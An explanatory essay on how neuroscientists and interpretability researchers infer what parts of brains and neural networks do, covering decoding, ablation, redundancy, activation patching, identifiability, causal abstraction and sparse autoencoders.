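Neuroscientists have no catalogue of standard parts, so they have to work out what each part of a brain does from recordings and interventions. For example, they might record from the brain of a mouse that has learned to wait a moment and then lick left or right. They find cells whose firing during the wait depends on which way the mouse is about to lick. To say that these cells hold the mouse's plan is to make several claims, and some of them need much stronger evidence than a recording.

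In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Zhimin Hu and colleagues distinguish such claims from one another and apply the same reasoning to brains and artificial networks.

### From information to organisation

Researchers could make any of these claims about the mouse's cells:

1. Information is present in the cells. Anyone who knows how they are firing can tell which way the mouse will lick.
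2. The brain uses that information. Circuits closer to the tongue read it and act on it.
3. The cells matter causally. Changing their activity changes the licking.
4. The cells play a specific role. For instance, they store the direction during the wait, and don't merely keep other cells excitable enough to store it.
5. The roles fit together in a specific way. Cells on the two sides of the brain might each store the direction, or the left side might store it and drive the right.

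Evidence for a claim on this list generally doesn't establish the ones below it. The order isn't perfectly strict, because if the brain uses the information in some cells, changing those cells must make a difference in at least some situations. But a part can matter causally even though nothing uses the information that researchers find in it. For example, the current in a computer's power cable rises and falls with the processor's work, so an eavesdropper can learn something about the program from it. Cutting the cable also stops the computer, but nothing inside the computer uses the information about the program that the current carries.

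Before making any of these claims, researchers have to choose which parts of the system to study, and Hu and colleagues want them to treat that choice as a hypothesis. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in which researchers excluded every neuron that was selective for a feature of the task. The researchers could still read those features from the combined activity of the remaining neurons, so a search for selective neurons would have missed some of the information. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. But single units aren't always the wrong choice, since other researchers have found units with a recognisable meaning and changed a network's behaviour by manipulating them.

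### Decoding and use

Neuroscientists say they can decode something from brain activity when a statistical method can recover it from a recording. *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) examines how much decodable information is in a form the brain could use. The study used fMRI scans, which track blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity and divide the brain into small cubes called voxels.

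Activity in a cluster of neighbouring voxels is a list of numbers, so each picture a person looks at gives one point in a space with many dimensions. A program searches for a flat boundary that separates the points for animate things, such as faces and animals, from those for inanimate things. If the boundary also sorts new points better than chance, the cluster contains information about animacy. The researchers repeated this across the scanned part of the brain.

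That shows the information is present. The researchers then tested whether the brain uses it. They reasoned that if the brain applies a similar boundary, objects far from it should be easier to sort, so people should sort them faster. The scans came from two groups of 15 people. One group had looked at 92 pictures and the other at 118, both while doing an unrelated task. For each distinction, 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could. The researchers then checked, at each location in the brain, whether people reacted faster to objects farther from the boundary.

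| Distinction | Voxels where the distinction was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (92 pictures) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (118 pictures) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for both |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

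The researchers could decode animacy along the whole pathway the brain uses to recognise objects, but this information predicted reaction times mostly in the middle and later stages. In the second group, whose scans covered the whole brain, they could also decode animacy in prefrontal cortex, but found no evidence that it was in a usable form there.

The zeros don't show that the brain makes no use of the information. People can tell humans from animals, so their brains must use some information to do it, but the test found none. Grootswagers and colleagues note more generally that their test relies on the assumption that the brain reads its own activity roughly as the program does, and that it could miss information the brain pools from several areas or uses in another task. They also say that people might look for signs of an animal and answer "inanimate" when they find none, in which case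 distance from the boundary wouldn't matter for the inanimate pictures.

A correlation with reaction times also does not prove that the brain uses the decoded information. For example, large or colourful objects might be easier both to recognise and to decode. Grootswagers and colleagues say that the critical test would be an intervention. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, agree that a link to behaviour makes a better case than decoding alone, but they call a simple correlation between a decoder's performance and a person's relatively weak evidence.

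Interpretability researchers have found the same gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. They train small programs called probes to recover properties, such as the tense of a verb, from a network's internal activity. According to Hu and colleagues, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that language models can encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in recovering a property doesn't necessarily reflect how much that property matters to the model's behaviour. In an artificial network, at least, researchers can easily test whether the information matters by removing it and seeing whether the output changes.

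### Prediction without causation

It might seem that better recordings could close the gap, if they showed the order in which things happen. A system with only three parts shows why they may not. Let X be active or inactive at random. X drives Y after one step, and it drives Z, by a separate connection, after two:

Y(t) = X(t−1)

Z(t) = X(t−2)

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
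| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Z's activity always matches what Y's was one step earlier. In a recording of only Y and Z, Y would therefore predict Z perfectly, and a Granger causality test would indicate that Y influences Z. But Y has no connection to Z, and silencing Y doesn't change Z's activity.

The obvious remedy is to record X as well. Here, that doesn't help. The value of X two steps ago and the value of Y one step ago are always the same number, so for any weight w, this equation fits the recording perfectly:

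Z(t) = w·X(t−2) + (1−w)·Y(t−1)

A different system, in which X drives Y and Y drives Z, would produce the same recording. No amount of further recording could distinguish the two systems, but silencing Y once would.

Real cells are noisy, and noise can help. If Y sometimes deviates from X and those deviations never reach Z, a statistical method can learn that Y is irrelevant. But it needs a very good recording of X. Suppose X varies around zero with a variance of 1, Y contains some noise of its own with a variance of 0.1, and the recording of X also contains noise with a variance of 0.1. The best linear prediction of Z is then approximately:

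Z(t) ≈ 0.48·(recorded X, two steps ago) + 0.48·(Y, one step ago)

The recordings of X and Y are equally imperfect copies of what drives Z, so the method averages them. It attributes half the influence on Z to Y, though Y has none. More data would make the estimate of 0.48 more precise but would not correct it. If the recording of X were even noisier, the method would attribute most of the influence to Y.

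Das and Fiete, in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, found a broader version of this problem. A recurrent circuit is one whose connections form loops. When those connections are strong, the activity of many cells rises and falls together, whether or not the cells connect directly. An algorithm that estimates the wiring should not infer a connection between two cells if a shared input already explains why they fire together. Das and Fiete show that when correlations are strong and an algorithm's model doesn't quite match how the circuit works, even sophisticated algorithms don't fully account for such correlations, and so infer connections that don't exist. They think some mismatch between the model and a real brain is inevitable.

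The errors persist even with recordings from every cell and, as Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) stresses, regardless of how much data there is. This challenges the claim that neuroscience mainly lacks data. In practice, researchers record only some of the cells, which makes the errors worse. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning and functional coupling* traces systematic errors to unrecorded activity that is correlated over time, and finds that they are more severe where neurons are more strongly coupled.

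Recordings can also fail to reveal an influence that exists. In *Hierarchy between forelimb premotor and primary motor cortices and its manifestation in their firing patterns*, researchers studied two motor areas that influence each other unequally. In network models fitted to their data, the areas differed in how much they depended on input from each other, not in how much they received. The researchers warn that firing patterns alone may not reveal such a hierarchy.

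Das and Fiete suggest reducing the false connections with a brief input that suppresses the whole circuit. The input pushes the circuit far from its usual activity, and researchers record what the cells do while it is there. This is already an intervention, though a fairly crude one that doesn't require access to individual cells.

### Ablation and redundancy

Silencing Y gave the right answer about X, Y and Z because the system had no spare parts. Consider another system with three parts, A, B and C, which produces an output whenever the following is true:

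(A and B) or C

Suppose all three parts are active, and an experimenter tries every possible ablation.

| Silenced | A and B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | on | on | on |
| A | off | on | on |
| B | off | on | on |
| C | on | off | on |
| A and B | off | on | on |
| A and C | off | off | off |
| B and C | off | off | off |
| A, B and C | off | off | off |

Every single ablation looks harmless. An experimenter who stopped there, as Jonas and Kording did with the chip's transistors, would conclude that the output depends on none of the parts. Silencing two at a time reveals more, but only if the pair includes C. The pair A and B looks as harmless as either of them alone. (With three parts there are only three pairs to try. The number of combinations grows very quickly as parts are added.)

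The results also depend on what the system is doing at the time. If C is inactive, silencing either A or B stops the output, and silencing C makes no difference. A and B now look essential and C looks useless, although the wiring has not changed. An ablation therefore shows what a part contributes given the state of the other parts, so "A has no effect" may be true in one situation and false in another.

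Monkeys and other primates can start a quick eye movement, or saccade, through either the frontal eye field, an area of the cortex, or the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that prepare the movement, and electrically stimulating either one makes the eyes move. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, permanently losing one of these areas disrupts an animal's saccades only for a while, but losing both causes lasting trouble. A researcher who destroyed only one area, and tested the animal only after it had recovered, might wrongly conclude that the area has nothing to do with eye movements.

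Language models can also hide what a part does. They contain attention heads, parts that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Hu and colleagues cite work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda from 2024, which found that when researchers ablate some of these heads, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss. The result of an ablation is therefore a difference:

measured effect = what the part contributed − what later parts made up

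Suppose a head adds 5 points to the score of the correct next word, and later parts raise that score by 3 points when the head is missing. An experimenter who removes the head will measure an effect of only 2 points. The amount of repair varies from one input to another, so researchers can't simply add a fixed correction. The name "self-repair" is slightly misleading, because the model's weights don't change. Its later parts compute something different because they receive different inputs.

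### The zebra finch's song

Redundancy and self-repair make parts look less important than they are. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports cases of the opposite error, in which silencing a brain area made it look necessary for something the animal could do without that area.

An adult male zebra finch sings a courtship song that it learned when young and repeats with great precision. Neuroscientists believe that the song's timing is generated by a brain area called HVC, which receives excitatory signals from another area, Nif. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds just starting to learn. When the researchers injected the same dose slightly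 above Nif, the song did not change, so the drug must have been acting on Nif itself.

The researchers had also permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, and when those birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. This suggests that Nif isn't essential to the song, even though the evidence above makes it look essential.

The same thing happened in rats. The animals had learned to press a lever twice with a gap of 700 milliseconds, and each had developed its own precise movements for doing so. Earlier work had shown that rats can keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. But muscimol in the motor cortex disrupted it badly, and so did stimulating the area with light too weakly to make a resting rat move. One rat had both treatments, muscimol and later removal of its motor cortex. The lowest dose of muscimol the researchers used impaired its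 performance, but ten days after the removal it performed as well as ever.

Such a mismatch can be explained in two ways. The traditional explanation is that the area does matter, but other circuits learn to take over its job after permanent damage. They have no time to do this during a brief silencing. The other is that the area never did the job, and suddenly silencing it upset the circuit that did.

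To find out which was right for the finches, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side of the brain with an electric current. They tried this in 11 birds and destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four. HVC's background activity dropped sharply at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds began to sing again after a little over an hour on average, and at first some of their songs were badly degraded. By the second day the songs were reliably back to normal, and HVC's activity during singing was recovering its old pattern. The earlier birds hadn't sung for two days after surgery, which had hidden this disruption and recovery.

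Otchy and colleagues explain the recovery by homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to adjust themselves so that their activity stays within a normal range. In their computer model of HVC, groups of cells fire one after another in a chain, with the help of input from Nif. When that input disappears, many cells no longer reach the voltage at which they fire, so the chain runs slowly and often stops partway. The cells then gradually become more excitable until the chain works without Nif. The model predicted that birds that had just lost Nif would sing more slowly and stop early more often, and for a while they did both.

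The traditional explanation doesn't easily account for the fact that both rats and birds regained their old skills without practising them. A circuit that had to learn the job from scratch would presumably need practice, and would be unlikely to arrive at the same individual movements or song. This argument seems convincing for the finches, where the researchers watched HVC recover, though they can't exclude mechanisms other than the one in their model. The rat experiment is weaker evidence, because nobody had yet worked out which circuits produce the lever presses.

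The researchers describe their finding with a distinction from genetics. A circuit is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour requires the circuit to be active at that moment but doesn't depend on information from it, and instructive if the circuit supplies information or computation that isn't available elsewhere. Nif is permissive for singing a song the bird already knows. It may well be instructive for other things, since young birds need it to learn a song by imitation.

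*Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics (the control of neurons with light), wasn't surprised that temporary and permanent changes had different effects. Deisseroth said the brain is a dynamic system that works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of the picture. That is fair, but many researchers had used temporary silencing to find out which area performs a function. Silencing Nif with muscimol correctly shows that Nif affects song, but wrongly suggests that the song is stored there.

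### From an effect to a role

Silencing a part is a poor way to tell whether it is permissive or instructive, because losing either kind stops the behaviour. A better intervention keeps the part running but changes what it conveys. In artificial networks, researchers often do this by activation patching. They save a part's activity while the network runs on one input, then substitute it for that part's activity during a run on a different input.

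Suppose a language model is completing a sentence about Mary, and researchers replace the activity of one of its attention heads with that head's activity from a sentence about John. If the head conveys the name, the model should now write "John". If the head only keeps later parts of the model in their normal working range, activity from another ordinary sentence should do that equally well, and the model should still write "Mary". Ablating the head might spoil the answer whichever role it has.

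Hu and colleagues note that patching results can change with how researchers alter the input and which score they use to measure the effect. They advise researchers to state in advance what operation they think a part performs and what should follow from it. The prediction should cover where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change, and which should stay roughly the same. In the example, a head that conveys only the name shouldn't affect the verb.

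This is a demanding standard for much of neuroscience. Researchers have damaged, drugged and electrically stimulated the brain regions that respond to faces, and shown that this affects how people and monkeys perceive faces. Hu and colleagues accept that these regions are causally involved in seeing faces, but say that finding out what the regions compute takes explicit models and experiments designed around those models.

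Even a complete set of roles wouldn't show how the parts fit together. The system with the output "(A and B) or C" behaves in exactly the same way as one with this wiring:

(A or C) and (B or C)

Both systems give the same results in all eight rows of the ablation table. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to record an intermediate signal. When A is silenced and C is active, the "A and B" signal in the original system switches off, while the "A or C" and "B or C" signals in the other system both stay on. So the experimenter needs to intervene and record at the same time, with some idea of which signals to look for.

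### Silencing one or both sides of the mouse's cortex

Nuo Li and colleagues did something very similar with mice that had to remember which way to lick. While a mouse waits, cells in a frontal area called the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) fire in a pattern that predicts the direction. This pattern appears in both the left and right halves of the ALM, which are joined by the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two sides of the brain. Recordings alone leave at least four explanations open. Each half might store the direction independently. The two halves might form a single store that needs both. They might be two stores that can each work alone but correct each other. Or neither half might store anything.

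Shaul Druckmann, who worked on the study's models, described this last possibility to the BRAIN Initiative, the American research programme. He said the simplest idea was that the area was just copying what another area was doing.

In the experiments, which Yirka (2016) reported in *Mouse study shows how fault tolerance works in the brain*, the researchers used light to silence one half or both halves for part of the wait, and recorded what happened once the light went off. They also cut the corpus callosum. The four explanations predict different combinations of results:

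| Explanation | After silencing one half | After silencing both halves | After cutting the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate stores | the silenced half stays lost | both stay lost | each half keeps the signal |
| One store that needs both halves | both stay lost | both stay lost | the signal fails |
| Two stores that correct each other | the silenced half recovers | both stay lost | each half keeps the signal |
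| Copies of a store elsewhere | the silenced half recovers | both recover | each half keeps the signal |
| What the researchers found | the silenced half recovered | neither recovered | each half kept the signal |

The only explanation that fits all three results is an arrangement Druckmann compared to "two roller coasters running in parallel and connected with a big rubber band". If one car comes off its track, the other keeps going and pulls it back.

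If Li and colleagues had silenced one half and looked only at the licking, they would have seen little effect and might have decided that half wasn't needed. Recording from it showed that it lost the signal and then recovered it. It could still have been copying the signal from a store elsewhere, but silencing both halves ruled this out, just as silencing two parts revealed what C was doing in the "(A and B) or C" system. It also helped that the silencing was brief, because after a permanent lesion there would have been no recovery to record.

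The experiment addressed an easier problem than most. The researchers already knew which area to study and which signal to follow, and the anatomy had two obvious halves connected by a bundle of fibres. They had to choose among only a few possible arrangements of two parts. In most of the brain, nobody could narrow the possibilities to so few.

The double silencing also doesn't rule out every role for other areas. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* cites evidence that the preparatory activity in frontal cortex depends on the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and on the cerebellum. The double silencing excludes a store that doesn't depend on the ALM, but a loop through the ALM and these other areas remains possible, because silencing both halves of the ALM would break that loop too.

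A larger follow-up showed that the answer differs between mice. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both halves at once in 39 mice while silencing one half. The mice felt an object with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right depending on where it had been. In many mice, each half kept its signal while the other was silent, as the two-store explanation predicts. In others, silencing the left half wiped out the signal in the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. In these mice, the signal tended not to come back after the researchers silenced the left half.

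The mice had all felt the object with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left side of the brain. When the researchers trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right half drove the left instead. So the arrangement depended partly on the task, and it varied somewhat from session to session even within one mouse. On average, the mice still chose correctly 77% of the time after one half was silenced, compared with 84% normally. Those averages alone don't reveal that the group contained more than one arrangement.

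Chen and colleagues also noticed that the two-store arrangement has conflicting requirements. When one half is disrupted, it must not influence the working half, or the disruption would spread, but the working half must influence it so that it can recover. Their analysis suggests that the strength of the influence between the halves changes with the state of their activity. Fixed causal arrows would therefore be wrong here, as they were for the chip.

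Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that, after developing an account of how some parts fit together, researchers test which of its features hold when conditions change. If few do, they recommend reconsidering the choice of parts. They cite research on language models, which found that the procedure a circuit carries out stays fairly consistent across training and across model sizes, even when different components carry it out.

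## When several explanations fit the same system equally well

The wirings "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" produce the same output for every input, so nobody can tell them apart from their outputs alone, however many they collect.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence fits only one value of it. If an instrument measures only the sum of a and b, and the sum is 10, any number of readings will confirm the 10 without revealing whether a is 3 or 7. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, extend the idea to explanations. Once researchers have settled which tests an explanation must pass, it is identifiable if no rival passes them too. So identifiability depends on the evidence and the tests as well as on the system, and a new kind of measurement can restore it. (For the sum,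 a second instrument that measured a − b would do.)

An explanation can fail to be unique in three situations, which have different remedies. Two systems may behave identically from the outside but work differently inside. A single system may fit more than one algorithm, even when researchers can see everything inside it. Or a function may not depend on exact physical settings, so two animals can do the same thing with differently tuned neurons.

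### Machines that behave alike

The mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives an input, moves to a new state that depends on the input and the old state, and gives an output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and observe the outputs.

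Suppose a sealed box has a button and a lamp, and each press toggles the lamp. A machine with two states would do this, and so would one with four states arranged in a ring, with the lamp on in the first and third. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two. Another machine might have a thousand states, behave the same way for 999 presses, and then stop responding. An experimenter who gives up after 500 presses would miss the difference, because it takes at least 1,000 to distinguish this machine from the others.

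Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, even experiments on many identical copies, there are other machines, like the thousand-state one, that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from it. Testing a machine's behaviour alone therefore never rules out every alternative. If the experimenter also knows that the machine has at most some number of states, and that it can get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment settles how it will behave from then on. The experimenter still can't tell the two-state box from the four-state box, because they behave identically.

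### What opening the box settles

A very small neural network has the same problem. It takes a number x, multiplies it by a weight w₁ to get a hidden value h, and multiplies that by a second weight w₂ to get the output:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h = w₂w₁x

If the weights are 2 and 3, the output is 6x. Weights of 1 and 6 give the same output for every x, as do infinitely many other pairs, including −1 and −6.

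Looking inside the network removes the uncertainty. A researcher can read the weights, or record h when x is 1 and find either 2 or 1. Forcing h to 10 also distinguishes the two networks, as it gives an output of 30 in one and 60 in the other. Moore's result is therefore no obstacle to people who study artificial networks, since they can always examine the internals.

One network might double its input and then triple the result, while another passes its input along unchanged and then multiplies it by six. These could be described as two different computations, or as the same computation with the hidden value stored on a different scale. Both descriptions fit the weights, so it is not clear what researchers learn about the computation by inspecting them.

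With more hidden units, two networks can differ by much more than scale. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network does a given task as well as possible. Hidden units may carry information that the output never uses, or unwanted signals that the second layer cancels. For a network that reports where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that kept the outputs correct while the hidden activity, plotted with one point per item, formed the outline of an elephant. They also arranged the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any training image.

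Neuroscientists often compare two brains, or a brain and an artificial network, by checking which stimuli produce similar activity in each. These comparisons can be misleading. Braun and colleagues show that networks with the same function can have quite different patterns of similarity, and that networks with different functions can have the same pattern.

They also found a condition that narrows the options. Suppose each weight in the 6x network varies randomly by a small amount with variance s. When x is 1, the average squared error in the output is approximately:

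error ≈ s·(w₁² + w₂²)

That is 13s for weights of 2 and 3, and 37s for weights of 1 and 6. Setting both weights to √6, about 2.45, gives the minimum of 12s. All of these networks multiply noise in the input by six, so it doesn't favour any of them. Braun and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. The networks that best withstand noise in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities, which is determined by the task. Single units may still differ, because the hidden activity can be rotated or reflected. Requiring networks to withstand noisy inputs or do well on new data doesn't narrow the options in this way.

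Synapses are noisy, and common ways of training artificial networks tend to favour small weights, so real systems may well lie in the narrower set. That would explain why researchers often find similar activity in different networks that do the same task. But Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this is a tendency, which researchers have to check in each case.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

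Méloux and colleagues tested whether full access to a network leads to a single explanation. They trained networks so small that a computer could list nearly every candidate explanation and check each one. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Interpretability researchers usually use one of two approaches, and the study covered both. The first is to look for a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then work out what its units do. The XOR network contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly. The researchers then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, requiring the reading to fit the unit's activity on all the test data. They found an average of about 536 consistent readings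 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

A single unit can support several readings because its activity is a number, and a logic gate's output is only 0 or 1. Someone has to decide where to draw the line. Suppose a unit simply adds its two inputs:

| A | B | Activity | Read as 1 if above 0.5 | Read as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
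| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit is an OR gate with the lower line and an AND gate with the higher one. The trained networks had the same ambiguity. One circuit that the study lists in full has 24 readings. One of its first-layer units counts as "not both" if the line is at −0.003 and as "neither" if it is at 0.321. A second unit can be read in the same two ways, and the consistent explanations always give the two units opposite roles.

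Some of this ambiguity comes from insisting on describing units as logic gates. The obvious description of the unit in the table, that it adds, is unambiguous. But researchers who study large networks also want to describe units in terms of simple categories, such as whether a word is a name, and they too have to decide how much activity counts as a yes.

The second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers looked for both in the same network, and both perfectly passed the usual test, a form of activation patching, in a total of 159 places.

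These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas that fit their limit on depth, and only four passed. In logical terms, all four are versions of "at least one, but not both". Two differ only in what they label 0 and 1, and the other two repeat a step. The test did not establish where the network carries out this logic, however, and in the first network two different procedures passed.

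The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. As the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a location, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, presumably because it left fewer spare units.

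All of these networks are tiny, and nobody can list every explanation of a large one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. That suggests the problem doesn't disappear as networks grow, but this network is still much smaller than a language model.

The researchers found that looking for the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Simplicity is also hard to define. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván examine three widely used tests of a circuit: it should do the task as well as the whole model, contain everything the model uses for the task, and contain nothing irrelevant. In their example, unit A does the task alone, while a second unit always outputs +1 and a third always outputs −1, so those two cancel. Removing just one of the two ruins the output,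 so the usual check for irrelevant parts finds none. The three-unit circuit therefore passes all three tests, as does A by itself.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The test that both XOR procedures passed comes from causal abstraction, the theory that an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory as a common language for interpretability, to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's inner workings. Researchers have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains.

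Suppose a network receives four objects and has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match, or neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, L for "the left pair matches" and R for "the right pair matches", and it answers yes when L and R are equal. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher does the following:

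1. Choose some part of the network's activity that might represent L.
2. Pick two inputs. Say the first is cup, cup, hat, shoe, so L is true, R is false and the answer is no. The second is cup, hat, shoe, shoe, so L is false.
3. In the algorithm, run the first input but replace L with its value from the second. L and R are now both false, so the answer becomes yes.
4. In the network, run the first input but replace the chosen activity with the same activity from the second. See whether the network's answer also becomes yes.
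5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

The resulting percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy. Measuring it is a stricter test than decoding, and it improves on plain activation patching because the algorithm predicts the result of every swap in advance.

The first step can be difficult because a network may not keep L in a unit of its own. If one unit holds L + R and another holds L − R, swapping either unit's activity changes both variables. But half the sum of the two units is L, and half their difference is R. A researcher can convert the activity into these coordinates, swap only L, and convert back. In practice, a computer program learns which conversion works best. Most studies allow only linear conversions, which add and subtract multiples of the units' activity, as in this example.

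### When the matching can be anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the conversion to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the conversion can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be counted one by one, as sentences can. It also requires every layer to keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart and to be able to lead to any of the possible outputs. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in the right order, and the network must do the task.

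This is enough because each input produces a different pattern of activity in each layer, so a sufficiently complicated conversion can identify the input from that pattern and assign the algorithm's variable whatever value it should have. After a swap, the conversion can turn the result back into a pattern of activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but the conversion has done the algorithm's computation, so we learn nothing from the test about how the network reaches its answers. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting, in which a model memorises its data.

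A proof that such a conversion exists doesn't mean that anyone could find it, so the researchers also tried to find one. On the task with two pairs of objects, L and R had seemed easy to find with linear conversions in the first layers and much harder in the third. With a nonlinear conversion, this difference vanished. A report of where the network keeps L would therefore have depended partly on the kind of conversion used.

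They also tested language models of several sizes on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match first checks the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. With a nonlinear conversion, it matched untrained models, whose weights were still random, with 100% accuracy. Untrained models can't do the task at all. (The theorem doesn't cover that case, so here the experiments went further than the proof.)

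Allowing only linear conversions blocks this trivial result. In a model with 410 million weights, linear matches were poor early in training and nearly perfect by the end, improving roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as they should in a good test. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored nonlinearly. The restriction may therefore cause researchers to miss a real variable, but if they allow every conversion, they will find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise and leave the choice to be made case by case.

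Their most useful clue comes from a smaller experiment, in which the nonlinear match broke down when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared while the program was learning the conversion. A conversion that works only for familiar names has presumably memorised them, so testing on new material should expose at least some of the empty matches. Such testing might still leave more than one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found their many matches for XOR without any elaborate conversion, so the linear restriction removes the absurd explanations but can still leave several reasonable ones.

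### Features that change from one run to the next

Researchers who don't start with an algorithm face a similar choice when they divide a network's activity into meaningful pieces. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the activity of one layer of the original by adding together a few patterns at a time from a long list. Researchers call these patterns features, and many seem to have a clear meaning, such as a place or a programming language.

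More than one list of features can fit the same activity equally well. For example, a network might be shown pictures of a single circle or square, coloured red or blue, and its activity for each picture might be the sum of a pattern for the colour and a pattern for the shape. An autoencoder with room for four features could learn "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and use two of them for each picture. It could also learn "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", and use one for each picture. Both lists reproduce the activity perfectly. The autoencoder's training favours the second because it uses fewer features at a time, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

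Something similar happens with sparse autoencoders, which divide a model's activity into features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues found that features from a large autoencoder often break down into features from a smaller one. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose changed only the random starting values between training runs. In one large autoencoder for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features were the same from one run to the next. Some other designs were more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

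That conclusion seems right, but the method is still very useful. A feature that reliably tracks Einstein does so whether or not another run would have found it. Researchers can't safely count the features, though, or treat a concept's absence from the list as evidence that the network lacks it.

### Different neurons, same rhythm

In animals, the internal mechanisms themselves vary. The best-known evidence comes from the stomach of crabs and lobsters, where a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes three types of neuron (PD, LP and PY) firing bursts of spikes in a repeating sequence. A common model of the circuit has three cells connected by seven inhibitory synapses. A modeller can vary the strength of each synapse and of each current through the cells' ion channels.

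In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the three-cell circuit and compared each one's rhythm with recordings from real lobsters. About 450,000 versions, or roughly 2%, were within the natural range on every feature they measured. Among these, a synapse or a current within a cell could be weak in one version and strong in another, yet the rhythms were practically indistinguishable.

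A 2026 study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found the same thing in a simpler model of the circuit with 15 adjustable settings. In one collection, all the circuits fired in the same order and with similar timing, but seven of the settings varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

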